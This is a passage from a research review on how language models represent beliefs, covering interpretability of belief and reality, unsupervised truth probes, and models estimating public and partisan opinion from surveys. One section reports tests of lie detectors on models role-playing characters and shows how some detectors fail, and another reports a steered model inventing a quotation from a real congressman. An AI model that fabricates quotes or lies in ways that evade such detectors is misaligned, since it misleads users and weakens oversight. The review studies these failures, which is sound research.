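The researchers found one such slice using only questions about belief, then tried it on questions about reality. It moved answers about reality 89 to 95 percent as far as it moved answers about belief, and a slice found with questions about reality worked about as well on questions about belief. OLMo-2 fell slightly below this range, averaging 87 percent, and a random slice scored about 3 percent. The result also held for materials. If the model kept believed and real colors in different places, the slice should have had little effect on answers about reality. Steele and colleagues call the slice a value slot, because it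 holds the color without specifying whether the color is believed or real.

The model chooses between belief and reality at the end of the question, in a different slice that the researchers call a router. To find it, they took a passage about another object in another color, such as one saying that someone believes a box is green. They copied a slice from the end of that passage into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real color. In every case, the model instead gave the color that Anna believed the cup to be. It would have said "green" if the slice had carried a color. A slice from a statement about reality switched the answer from the believed color to the real one.

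The two routers are largely separate, and the models depend on them to answer correctly. Removing the belief router from an ordinary run of OLMo-2 reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96 percent to zero, as its answers shifted toward the real color. Removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on reality questions from 100 percent to 2 percent. Removing a random slice had almost no effect.

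Written answers alone can't reveal this, because a model that gives the real color when asked about Anna's belief may never have stored the belief, or may have stored it and then selected the real color anyway. Selecting the real color would be an easy mistake, because the models usually completed the plain "The cup is" with that color. The same kind of mistake might also explain why models did so much better on KaBLE's false beliefs once they were told not to fact-check. Steele and colleagues did not test KaBLE's questions, so the connection is a guess.

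The study also shows how a probe can mislead. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe distinguished with perfect accuracy between color words from the sentence about belief and those from the sentence about reality, so the model records this difference right next to the color. But copying the value slot changes the answer without copying that record. A researcher who had only the probe result might have concluded that this record kept the two answers apart.

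The model stores beliefs it has to infer in the same slot as beliefs the text states. In a second kind of passage, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. In the base models, a slice that controlled stated beliefs also controlled Carol's inferred belief, and vice versa, with 74 to 97 percent of its usual effect. Changing whom Carol saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer 99 percent of the time. Steele and colleagues think the model infers Carol's belief through the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues described, but did not trace the steps.

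Models became able to answer the Carol questions between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Without worked examples, three models of about 3 billion parameters failed, either by leaning toward the last color mentioned or by answering erratically. Three models of about 7 billion, from different families, succeeded whatever the order of the sentences. Part of this jump depends on the prompt, because with four worked examples the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also got 87 percent right regardless of order. The examples did not help it when a belief conflicted with reality, because it then started to answer according to sentence order.

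The main limitation is the small set of templates. The experiments use a few sentence patterns, short names and a handful of colors, and the interventions were tested on 72 to 96 new combinations of these. The results show that the slot and the routers work for a new name or color, but not that a model uses the same parts when it reads a newspaper article in which several people disagree, or when someone half believes a claim. A router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", which is some evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend purely on wording, but the researchers checked this in only one model.

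### Searching for what the model holds true

The story about Anna gives the cup's real color. It is harder to find out what a model holds true about the world when no passage supplies the answer and the model's own reply may be wrong or dishonest. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. An ordinary probe needs examples that someone has already labeled true or false. If people don't know the answers, or their labels contain mistakes, the probe may learn what people believe instead.

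In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed *contrast-consistent search*, a method that needs no labels. The researcher writes out each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions. The researcher then subtracts the average internal state of all the "Yes" versions from the state of each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe converts each resulting state into a probability that the version is true.

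The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It looks for the probe that minimizes the following quantity, averaged over all the questions:

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add to 1. The second penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a good score, 0.01. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 also add to 1 but score 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.8 score 1.13.

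Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, corrected for a bias toward one option. Probes trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80 percent. This suggests that a probe can recover the correct answer from inside a model even when the model's own answer is wrong.

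*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the formula doesn't single out truth. A probe can satisfy it by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether Alice would answer it "yes". Such a probe gives the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 whenever Alice would say yes, and the reverse whenever she would say no. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never near 0.5, so the probe gets a perfect score of zero. A probe that tracked the truth would get the same score. Whether the search finds Alice's opinions or the truth depends on which is more prominent in the model's internal state.

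The researchers tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the task of determining whether movie reviews were positive. To each review they added a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from Alice, an expert whom everyone supposedly copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did badly at predicting whether the review was positive. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her view several times.

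Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might have detected only whether Alice's word ("positive" or "negative") matched the word at the end of the prompt. Another of their experiments avoided this problem because Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. The model had to identify the topic of a text, and the examples showed Alice answering correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave Alice's wrong answer. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

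In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a fix that removes much of the effect of a prominent distraction. They grouped questions with similar internal states and subtracted each group's average. When the movie prompts included Alice's opinion, this raised the average accuracy of contrast-consistent probes on Mistral-7B from 56 to 77 percent. They also found the original problem less severe than Farquhar and colleagues had. Few of the probes on Mistral followed Alice, and the experiment about companies did not replicate on any of the three models they tried.

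Laurito and colleagues say their repair doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would know. With or without the repair, a simpler type of probe was 66 percent accurate on a set of true and false claims when the prompt just asked whether an answer was true, and 79 percent accurate when the prompt described a careful Professor Smith.

### Lie detectors and role-play

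Later researchers mostly went back to probes trained with labels and used them as lie detectors. In September 2026, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues) tested eight earlier detectors on models playing people with false beliefs. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered factual questions as 15 characters, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes the Earth is at the center of the universe. Each model also answered as an ordinary assistant, for 8,916 answers in total. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said as the assistant, even if it fit the character.

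Most detectors seemed to work at first, but they could have succeeded just by detecting an instruction to play a character, which came with every false answer and no true one. When the researchers put both true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, several detectors did worse than chance.

They also tested for particular confusions. In one test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. In another, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the detector compares a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means it rates every false answer above every true one.

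| What the detector learned from | Separate instructions | Same role-play instruction | Nora's belief | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
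| New detector | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the Alice experiment seemed to track a character's beliefs, but the table suggests a different cause for the detectors' failures. The "Did you lie?" detector scored almost perfectly on Nora and failed badly on the brackets, so it was probably responding to whether the answer followed instructions. A flat-earther who says that the Earth is round is also breaking an instruction. Three other detectors scored below 0.65 on Nora, so confusion with a character's belief may still play a part in some cases.

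von Klinski and colleagues built the new detector by adding training examples in which the instructions demanded a wrong answer. It never scored below 0.9 on the role-play answers of any of the three models. There are probably more confusions to find, because on Gemma 4 the "Did you lie?" detector passed all the special checks almost perfectly and still scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play instruction.

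The role-play test includes only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so the truth and the assistant's usual answer are always the same. A good score therefore can't show which of the two the detector tracks. Contested claims have no agreed truth to check against, so the detector could at most reveal the assistant's usual answer.

### From characters to real groups

Farquhar and colleagues thought that models probably have internal features for the beliefs of political groups and cultures, because such features would help predict internet text. The closest evidence so far comes from *Persona Perspectives*, by Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (November 2026). They trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia, with no role-play. They then instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and applied the same probes to claims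 that divide the parties.

On ordinary facts, the probes stayed accurate under both the liberal and conservative instructions, except for one type of probe whose accuracy fell from 97 to 88 percent under the conservative instruction. On divisive claims, the probes' readings changed with the role. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the standard linear probe's median probability of truth was 86 percent with no instruction, 98 percent with the liberal instruction, and well below 50 percent with the conservative instruction.

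Some of these claims, such as the claim that massive fraud occurred in the 2020 election, are divisive, but evidence can settle them, so they are not contested in the sense used here. The moral statements, such as those on abortion and gun ownership, are a better fit. The median probability that a conservative position was acceptable ranged across probes from 3 to 21 percent under the liberal instruction and from 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one. So a probe that works well on plain facts may, on a contested claim, reflect the view of whichever side the model is playing.

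The change also resembles real differences in partisan language. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how a model's associations between pairs of ideas, such as "liberal" and "good", differ between the two roles. They compared these differences with those between two simple word models, one trained on liberal and one on conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The two sets of differences had an average correlation of 0.64 across eight language models.

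*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found a signal of the writer's party inside the same Llama model. Given one tweet from each party, a probe on the model's internal state scored the Republican's tweet as more Republican 94.5 percent of the time. When asked directly, the model named the right party for only 64.4 percent of tweets. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for pairs of tweets and the second is for single tweets, many of which contain no hint of party.

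Tam also pushed the model along this partisan direction while it completed sentences about policy. This often reversed the model's position, but it also led the model to make up statements by real people. After a mild push to the right, for example, the model quoted the Republican congressman Mo Brooks on taxes under Medicare for All. Brooks's party matched the push, but Tam could not trace the quotation to him. A model with a strong internal signal of party can therefore still misreport what a person believes.

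Neither study compared the model's internal state with what voters believe. Kozlowski and colleagues used GPT-5-mini's predictions of which side would endorse each claim, and both studies took their samples of partisan language mostly from politicians and the media. Both had the model speak as a partisan, or pushed it toward doing so, rather than asking it what share of Republicans holds a view. A direct test would train a probe to predict survey results from the model's internal state for some groups and questions, and try it on others. The researcher would then alter the part of the internal state that the probe reads and check whether the model's estimate for the group changes while its own answer to the question stays the same.

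## Matching the opinions of whole populations

Researchers usually take the right answer about a whole population from a poll, because they can't write it into the prompt as they did with Anna's cup. They measure how far a model's opinion distribution for a group, such as Democrats or Mongolians, is from the group's real answers to each poll question, then average that distance over many questions.

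*Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) tested an early version of this design. The researchers trained copies of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, each on a week of coronavirus news from one outlet, such as Fox News or NPR. They then checked whether each copy favored the answers that the outlet's audience gave in a Pew poll a week later. The models' scores correlated with the audiences' answers at 0.46, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra news.

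Other researchers described the respondent in the prompt instead of doing the extra training. According to Liu and colleagues, Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed these simulated respondents, or "silicon samples", in 2023 as a cheap substitute for people from different demographic groups. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues built a test called OpinionQA from about 1,500 questions in Pew surveys of Americans, and found that models' answers over-represented some groups and under-represented others. Esin Durmus and colleagues extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. Later studies often reuse questions from these two tests.

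### Three ways to get a distribution

A researcher can get a model's distribution in three ways. The first is to show the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it gives to each letter as its next word, which is the *log-probability distribution*. The second is to have the model answer many times and count the answers. The third is to ask the model for the percentages, which gives the *verbalized distribution*.

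Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the three methods. Their first task required no knowledge of people. They told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's next-word probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated figure. The results were much closer when the model wrote out the probabilities or a sequence of 30 flips.

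They then tested the models on opinions, using 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The table gives each model's average total variation distance from the real answers of the groups it was asked about (lower is better).

| Model | Verbalized | 30 answers in a row | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
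| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Uniform guess | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.363 |

All five models described opinion better than they simulated it. The log-probability distributions were less accurate than a uniform guess because they put nearly all the probability on one or two answers. Flattening them cut GPT-4's error to 0.273 but hardly helped Llama. Studies that relied on next-word probabilities, including much of the early work, therefore probably underestimated what models know about groups.

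The comparison is slightly biased against the rows of 30 answers, because even 30 answers drawn from the real distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. This sampling noise may explain some of GPT-4's gap between describing and simulating, but probably not all of Opus's much larger gap.

The figures average over two kinds of prompt, one that only named the group and one that also showed the group's real answers to five similar questions. The examples improved accuracy for every model except GPT-3.5. They also reduced stereotyping. When the prompt only named the group, the models' simulated Democrats had a 25 percent chance of saying they were "very likely" to read a given book, compared with 12 percent for real Democrats.

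Meister and colleagues also had crowd workers guess the distributions for the American questions and the books. Their average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's verbalized distributions. The researchers were not impressed, because people are known to misjudge the other party's opinions and nobody would replace a survey with such guesses. That is a good reason not to use models as survey respondents, but a weaker objection to asking an assistant what a group thinks, since the person asking might otherwise have only their own guess.

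### Emulation and estimation

Studies of simulated respondents had reached conflicting conclusions. Grief-Albert and colleagues suspected that researchers were mixing up estimation, where the model directly states what share of a group gives each answer, with emulation, where it answers many times as a member of the group. They tested both tasks on three pairs of models, each pair a base model and its post-trained version.

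The 59 questions came from Pew's 2019 survey, and each had four possible answers. The seven conditions were the American public as a whole, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and upper-income people.

For emulation, a base model continued an interview transcript in which the participant had already described themselves as, for example, a Democrat. A post-trained model was told to answer as a person with that attribute. Each model produced 100 free-text answers per question without seeing the answer options, and a separate model matched each answer to an option. For estimation, the models saw the options and wrote out percentages.

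The table shows the average total variation distance over the seven conditions. The uniform guess scored 0.271.

| Model | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not available | 0.142 | not available | not tested |

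Post-training made the two larger models better at estimating and all three much worse at emulating. The post-trained emulators did worse than a uniform guess. The base emulators beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons on total variation distance but in 20 of 21 on Wasserstein distance, so when they misplaced answers, they usually put them near the right option.

The smallest pair is an exception, because emulation by the 7-billion-parameter base model gave more accurate figures than asking either version for percentages. The base model's interview answers contained information about the public that direct questions didn't elicit from either version, so a small model's poor estimates don't prove that it has learned nothing about a group.

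Claude Opus 4.6 was the best estimator in every condition. Its error was 65 percent lower than a uniform guess's for very liberal people but only 26 percent lower for very conservative people. This is partly because very conservative respondents spread their answers more evenly, so the uniform guess was already fairly close.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the emulated groups differed from one another as much as the real ones do. For each pair of the six groups, they compared the distance between the real answers with the distance between the emulated ones. Base models typically shrank the differences to about 70 percent of their real size, while post-trained models typically doubled them. Base models were also better at showing which groups were close together and which were far apart.

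By one measure of shared word pairs, the post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' were, even though the researchers used a setting that encourages variety. This repetition may explain some of the doubling. If a model gives almost the same answer every time it plays a Democrat, and does likewise when it plays a Republican, the two sets of answers will either match or barely overlap.

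One possible explanation is that a post-trained model always speaks as the Assistant, so an emulated Democrat is one character playing another. Another is that post-training makes all of a model's output less varied. The experiment can't distinguish between these. It covered only economic questions, and it used only fairly small open-weight models because the leading companies don't release their base models. Errors in matching free-text answers to options also affected emulation but not estimation. The matching model agreed with a human on 74 percent of a sample of 200 answers.

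Of the two tasks, only estimation produces a belief report. If a model writes that 62 percent of Democrats hold a view, it has made a claim that a survey can contradict. When a model playing a Democrat calls the economic system unfair, it hasn't said how many Democrats agree, and it isn't a mistake if one simulated Democrat in ten disagrees. The researcher has to count the answers to get a claim about the group. A log-probability distribution isn't a report either, because the person asking sees the model's answer and not the probabilities behind it.

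### When the estimate and the answer disagree

A model may write that 40 percent of a country's people consider family very important and 35 percent rather important, yet choose "rather important" when it answers as one of them. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens in three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B), using World Values Survey questions from 66 countries and regions. When the prompt named the country, the answer with the highest written percentage differed from the answer with the highest log-probability for 37 percent of questions.

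The verbalized distributions were closer to real opinion overall than the log-probability distributions. They averaged 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80, on a score where 1 is a perfect match. But they were hardly better at identifying the most popular answer. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, they did slightly better for two models and slightly worse for Llama.

The advantage of the verbalized distributions was that they came closer to the real spread of opinion. On a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common), real opinion averaged 0.77. Without a named country, the verbalized distributions scored between 0.83 and 0.87 and the log-probability distributions between 0.17 and 0.51. Much of the benefit of asking for percentages may therefore come from the model predicting that people disagree, and less from better knowledge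 of what most of them think.

Liu and colleagues proposed taking a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most likely answer then matched the one the model would actually give on 95.6 percent of questions, up from 71.6 percent. But the average total variation distance from real opinion also rose, from 0.288 to 0.338. The method may therefore suit someone who wants to predict how simulated respondents will behave, but it is less accurate for finding out what a population thinks.

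### How Mongolia came second

Verbalized distributions are flat, which explains why Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo's percentages when the prompt named no country. The table compares OLMo's scores for three countries with the scores of a uniform guess. A score of 1 is again a perfect match. The last column shows how much of the gap between the uniform guess and a perfect score OLMo closed.

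| Country | OLMo | Uniform guess | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

The scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost identical, but for Mongolia a uniform guess does nearly as well as the model, while for the United States it does much worse. With no country in the prompt, the model also gave the same percentages every time, so the ranking can't measure the model's information about Mongolia in particular. When Liu and colleagues used their weighted average, which is less flat, Mongolia fell to tenth place.

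A fairer test would name the country and compare the model's estimate with both a uniform guess and the percentages the model gives when the prompt names no country. If the estimate moves closer to local opinion both when the prompt names Mongolia and when it names Myanmar, the model must contain some information about each country.

### Recalling a poll and predicting a new one

A model can also score well because it was trained on the poll's results. The Pew answers that Grief-Albert and colleagues used had been public for years when developers trained the models. Memorization isn't a problem for someone who only wants to know what Americans told Pew in 2019, but it makes the score weak evidence of how the model would do on a question nobody has asked or a group nobody has surveyed.

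The book survey gives some indirect evidence, because Meister and colleagues collected the ratings themselves and the models could not have read them. Naming the group helped the models less on books than on OpinionQA's published questions, probably because it is harder to guess which books a Republican would enjoy than what a Republican thinks about politics. Recall of published polls could also produce that pattern, but the human guessers showed it too, and they are unlikely to have memorized Pew's tables.

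Researchers can rule out recall by using a survey conducted after the model's training data ends. Chu and colleagues did something similar when they trained BERT on news from the week before each poll. Recall is harder to rule out with current assistants, because a company may update a model or let it search the web.

Another approach is to hide part of a survey and have a model predict the missing answers. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) did this with the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their views since 1972. The data included 68,846 people and 3,699 questions. A language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the text of each question into a list of numbers. A smaller network then learned to predict each person's answers from those numbers, the person's other answers and the year.

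Kim and Lee measured the chance that their method would rank a random "agree" answer above a random "disagree" answer, where 0.5 is guessing. The method scored 0.862 when they hid a question in some years but left it in others, and 0.701 when they hid it in every year. So even with extensive information about each respondent, the method was much better at filling in missing answers to a question it had seen than at predicting answers to a new one. Larger language models did better on new questions, though all the models tested were small by current standards.

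Hiding one question may not be enough, because surveys tend to include related questions. If a person's views on government environmental policy stay in the training data, their views on climate change are easy to guess. Kim and Lee therefore also removed whole blocks of related questions in some tests. They also compared their predictions with other organizations' polls from years when the General Social Survey had not included the question, and reported strong results.

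The date of the survey matters even when recall isn't a problem, because models have usually been trained on text from years after the poll. Grief-Albert and colleagues acknowledge that their models' answers might mix several periods. Their estimation prompt specifies the group but not the year, so the models had no instruction to describe the public of 2019.

### Countries and minorities with little written about them

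Models learn from text, so they should do worse on groups that appear in little of it. Liu and colleagues tested this in 11 countries and regions with a separate quiz on everyday matters such as food, holidays and school. The opinion distributions that models stated tended to be closer to public opinion in places where the models scored higher on the quiz, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.80 depending on the model and the type of question. Eleven places is a small sample. The prompt for the opinion questions also named no country, so the result could mean that a model's default percentages resemble opinion in the countries most covered in its training text.

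National averages can also hide errors about minorities. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta S P and colleagues, 2026) compared several models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Describing the respondent in the prompt or asking in a local language reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

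Shankar and colleagues used log-probability distributions, which tend to make models look worse than asking them to write out percentages does, so some of the mismatch may come from the method. The method is less likely to explain why the models did worse on religion than on other subjects, since it was the same for both.

A model isn't necessarily most accurate about the country it comes from, either. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models how important God is in the lives of people of different ages, sexes and education levels in the United States, Slovakia and China. Qwen3-4B, built by the Chinese company Alibaba, made its largest errors on Chinese people. It was by far the smallest of the three models, and the comparison rests on a single question, so the result is weak evidence about Chinese models in general.

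### Training on surveys

If a model's answers don't match a population's opinions, developers can train it further on survey results. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, did this with Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, using about 70 percent of the questions in OpinionQA. The model's average Wasserstein distance from American opinion was 0.22 across the whole set before training, and 0.13 after training on the questions held out of training.

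More than half of that improvement may have come from learning to spread probability more evenly. When Jo flattened the original model's distributions by one fixed amount, without further training, the average fell to 0.17. The rest of the improvement suggests that the model learned something about which answers Americans prefer. Training on one topic carried over better to another when the two were closely related, such as politics and trust in institutions.

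Jo trained one version on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and as a side effect it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

This training may also make assertions and belief reports harder to keep apart. In Jo's example, the prompt contains a question about whether the government should spend more on education, along with the possible answers, but doesn't mention the American public. About 54 percent of Americans called such spending a top priority, so training pushes the model to give that answer about 54 percent of the time. The model may therefore be learning to give the public's opinions as its own instead of reporting what the public thinks. Naming the population in each training question might avoid this, though Jo didn't test it.

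Training can also fix errors about one group while creating errors about another. Czolgowski and Iyasele studied the five groups that Bielik-11B, a Polish model, described worst. One typical error concerned American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. On a scale from 1 to 10, 37 percent of them rated the importance of God as 10, but the model chose 5 about nine times in ten. The researchers then trained the model on the five groups' answers to other questions in the World Values Survey. Its error on the question about God fell by 16.8 percent, and its descriptions of all five groups improved. But its worst errors were now about elderly people in China instead of elderly people in the United States, a change that the average error does not show.

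### Whether the same people hold both views

Most survey comparisons score each question separately, so they don't test whether a model captures which opinions people hold together. Suppose half of a population supports a new tax and half supports a new road. The same half may support both, or every supporter of the road may oppose the tax. A model could get both percentages exactly right without capturing which of these is true.

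Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, compared the World Values Survey answers of ten groups, including Germans, women, older people and conservatives. For each pair of questions, they checked whether groups that scored high on one also tended to score high on the other. They then checked whether a model's simulated answers showed the same correlations.

One study compared two ways of simulating the groups with the same small model, Phi-3 Mini. The first described the group in the prompt, and the second used versions of the model that earlier researchers had trained on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. The trained versions generally did better on individual questions. But their pattern of relationships between questions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the pattern in the real survey, compared with 0.16 for the prompted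 model. The correlation between two random halves of the real survey was 0.999.

Williams and colleagues suggest that training a separate version for each group may have let the versions drift apart in unrelated ways. Neither method did well, but the model is small and old, and larger models may do much better. The researchers compared average answers across only ten groups and didn't check whether individual simulated people held consistent views. They also used emulation throughout and never asked the model directly what share of people who support one policy also support the other.

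### Right about more people, wrong about the total

A method can also become more accurate about individuals and less accurate about the group they belong to. Suppose five people in a group of ten would say yes and five would say no. One set of predictions has five yeses and five noes but is right about only four people. Another predicts yes for eight people, including all five who would say it, and is right about seven. The second set is more accurate about individuals, but it puts support at 80 percent when the real figure is 50 percent.

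Huang and Lee (2026) found a real case of this in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the age, sex, education, income, religion and party leaning of 340 Americans who took the 2022 General Social Survey. The models had to predict how each person had answered two questions, one on whether vaccines are safe and one on their confidence in the federal government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. The researchers varied the prompt's style and where it mentioned party.

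Agreement with individuals rose in 23 of 24 comparisons between prompts, though often by too little to rule out chance. The overall distribution clearly improved in 15 comparisons and clearly got worse in two. Both of those involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the question about federal oversight, when the prompt presented the person as a formal survey record instead of describing them casually. In one of the two, agreement rose only because the predictions became more spread out, and the errors did not shrink. So agreement with individuals can rise while the overall distribution gets worse, but this was uncommon here and came from changes to the prompt, not from training.

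The more common problem was that the models' initial predictions misrepresented the group. On vaccine safety, 70 percent of real respondents agreed that vaccines are safe, 26 percent were neutral and 4 percent disagreed. With the basic prompt, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent would disagree. Gemini 3 Flash was close on average but put 63 percent of people in one category. None of the models predicted a neutral answer for more than 5 percent of people, perhaps because they inferred an opinion from each profile even when the person had none.

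If a model's knowledge that vaccines are safe influenced its predictions, the model would overestimate how many people agree. GPT-5.4-mini did overestimate agreement, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimated it. An error toward the truth in one model is therefore weak evidence that the model's knowledge of the truth caused the error.

An ordinary statistical model that used the same six facts about each person came closer than the language models to the real distribution on both questions in nearly every comparison. It had an advantage because Huang and Lee had fitted it to other people's answers in the same survey, which the language models never saw. On vaccine safety, all three language models made larger errors about Republicans than about Democrats. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error was 2.7 times as large for Republicans.

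## Reporting what political factions believe

Training data contains a great deal about what divides political parties, and perhaps less about how many members hold each view. A model can therefore be right about which way each party leans and still caricature both. It can also be good at one kind of report and bad at another, just as a party activist may know every argument for a tax cut but badly misjudge how many fellow members want one. To give the right percentages, a model needs information about how common each view is. To state members' reasons, it needs their arguments. To write as a member well enough that other members can't tell, it also needs their tone and choice of detail.

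### How far apart models place the parties

*Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested averages, using ten questions from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a survey of Americans that began in 1948. One question uses a scale from 1 (the government should see to it that everyone has a job and a good standard of living) to 7 (people should get ahead on their own). Respondents place themselves, the Democratic Party and the Republican Party on this scale.

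The researchers asked six models the question about the parties: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B. They repeated each question 20 times and compared the models' average placements with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves. The table shows how many points apart the two parties were on three of the seven-point scales.

| Question | Members' own answers | People's guesses | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
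|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government guarantee of jobs | 1.45 | 1.88 | 3.90 | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Defense spending | 1.01 | 1.49 | 3.05 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| Government aid to Black Americans | 1.29 | 1.33 | 3.10 | 4.88 | 2.00 |

Over all nine seven-point questions, the real gap between the parties averaged 1.1 points. People's estimates averaged 1.5, about a third too high. Llama 2's averaged 2.2, and GPT-3.5's averaged 3.7, more than three times the real gap. Not every gap was exaggerated. For example, Llama 2 put both parties at 4 on the rights of people accused of crimes, where the real gap was half a point.

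GPT-4's errors were larger for Democrats. In a separate check across the ten questions, it put Republicans about half a point too far to the right and Democrats about a point and a half too far to the left. On aid to Black Americans, it placed Republicans almost exactly where they placed themselves, at 5.1, but put Democrats at 2.0 when their real average was 3.8.

Jeoung and colleagues also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about matters such as loyalty, authority and preventing harm. They compared the models' predictions with answers from 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. Most models exaggerated how much Republicans value loyalty and authority, but their predictions for harm and purity were close to Republicans' actual answers. Llama 3 8B was the exception and often underestimated Republicans' scores.

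The ANES comparison probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the question asks where "the Democratic Party" stands, while the benchmark is where Democratic respondents place themselves. A model could be right about the party's leaders or platform and still be wrong about its voters. However, people answered the same question and their guesses came much closer, so the wording can't explain the whole difference.

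The other problem is that the survey respondents and the models may have been describing the parties at different times. The average for aid to Black Americans comes from about 40,000 people, far more than one election survey interviews, so it must combine many years. Respondents were guessing about the parties at the time, while the prompt gave the models no date. If the parties have moved apart since the early surveys, a model that correctly described recent Democrats and Republicans would seem to exaggerate. A fairer test would ask about "people who called themselves Democrats in 2020" and use only that year's answers.

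Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.6 gave fairly accurate percentages for both parties in the test by Grief-Albert and colleagues. But they checked for exaggerated party differences only in emulation, where post-trained models typically doubled the differences. The evidence that models exaggerate these differences when asked directly therefore comes from older models.

### How a minority view comes to stand for a party

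Jeoung and colleagues explain the exaggeration with the *representativeness heuristic*, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. People who use it judge a group by the traits that set it apart from other groups, even if few members have them.

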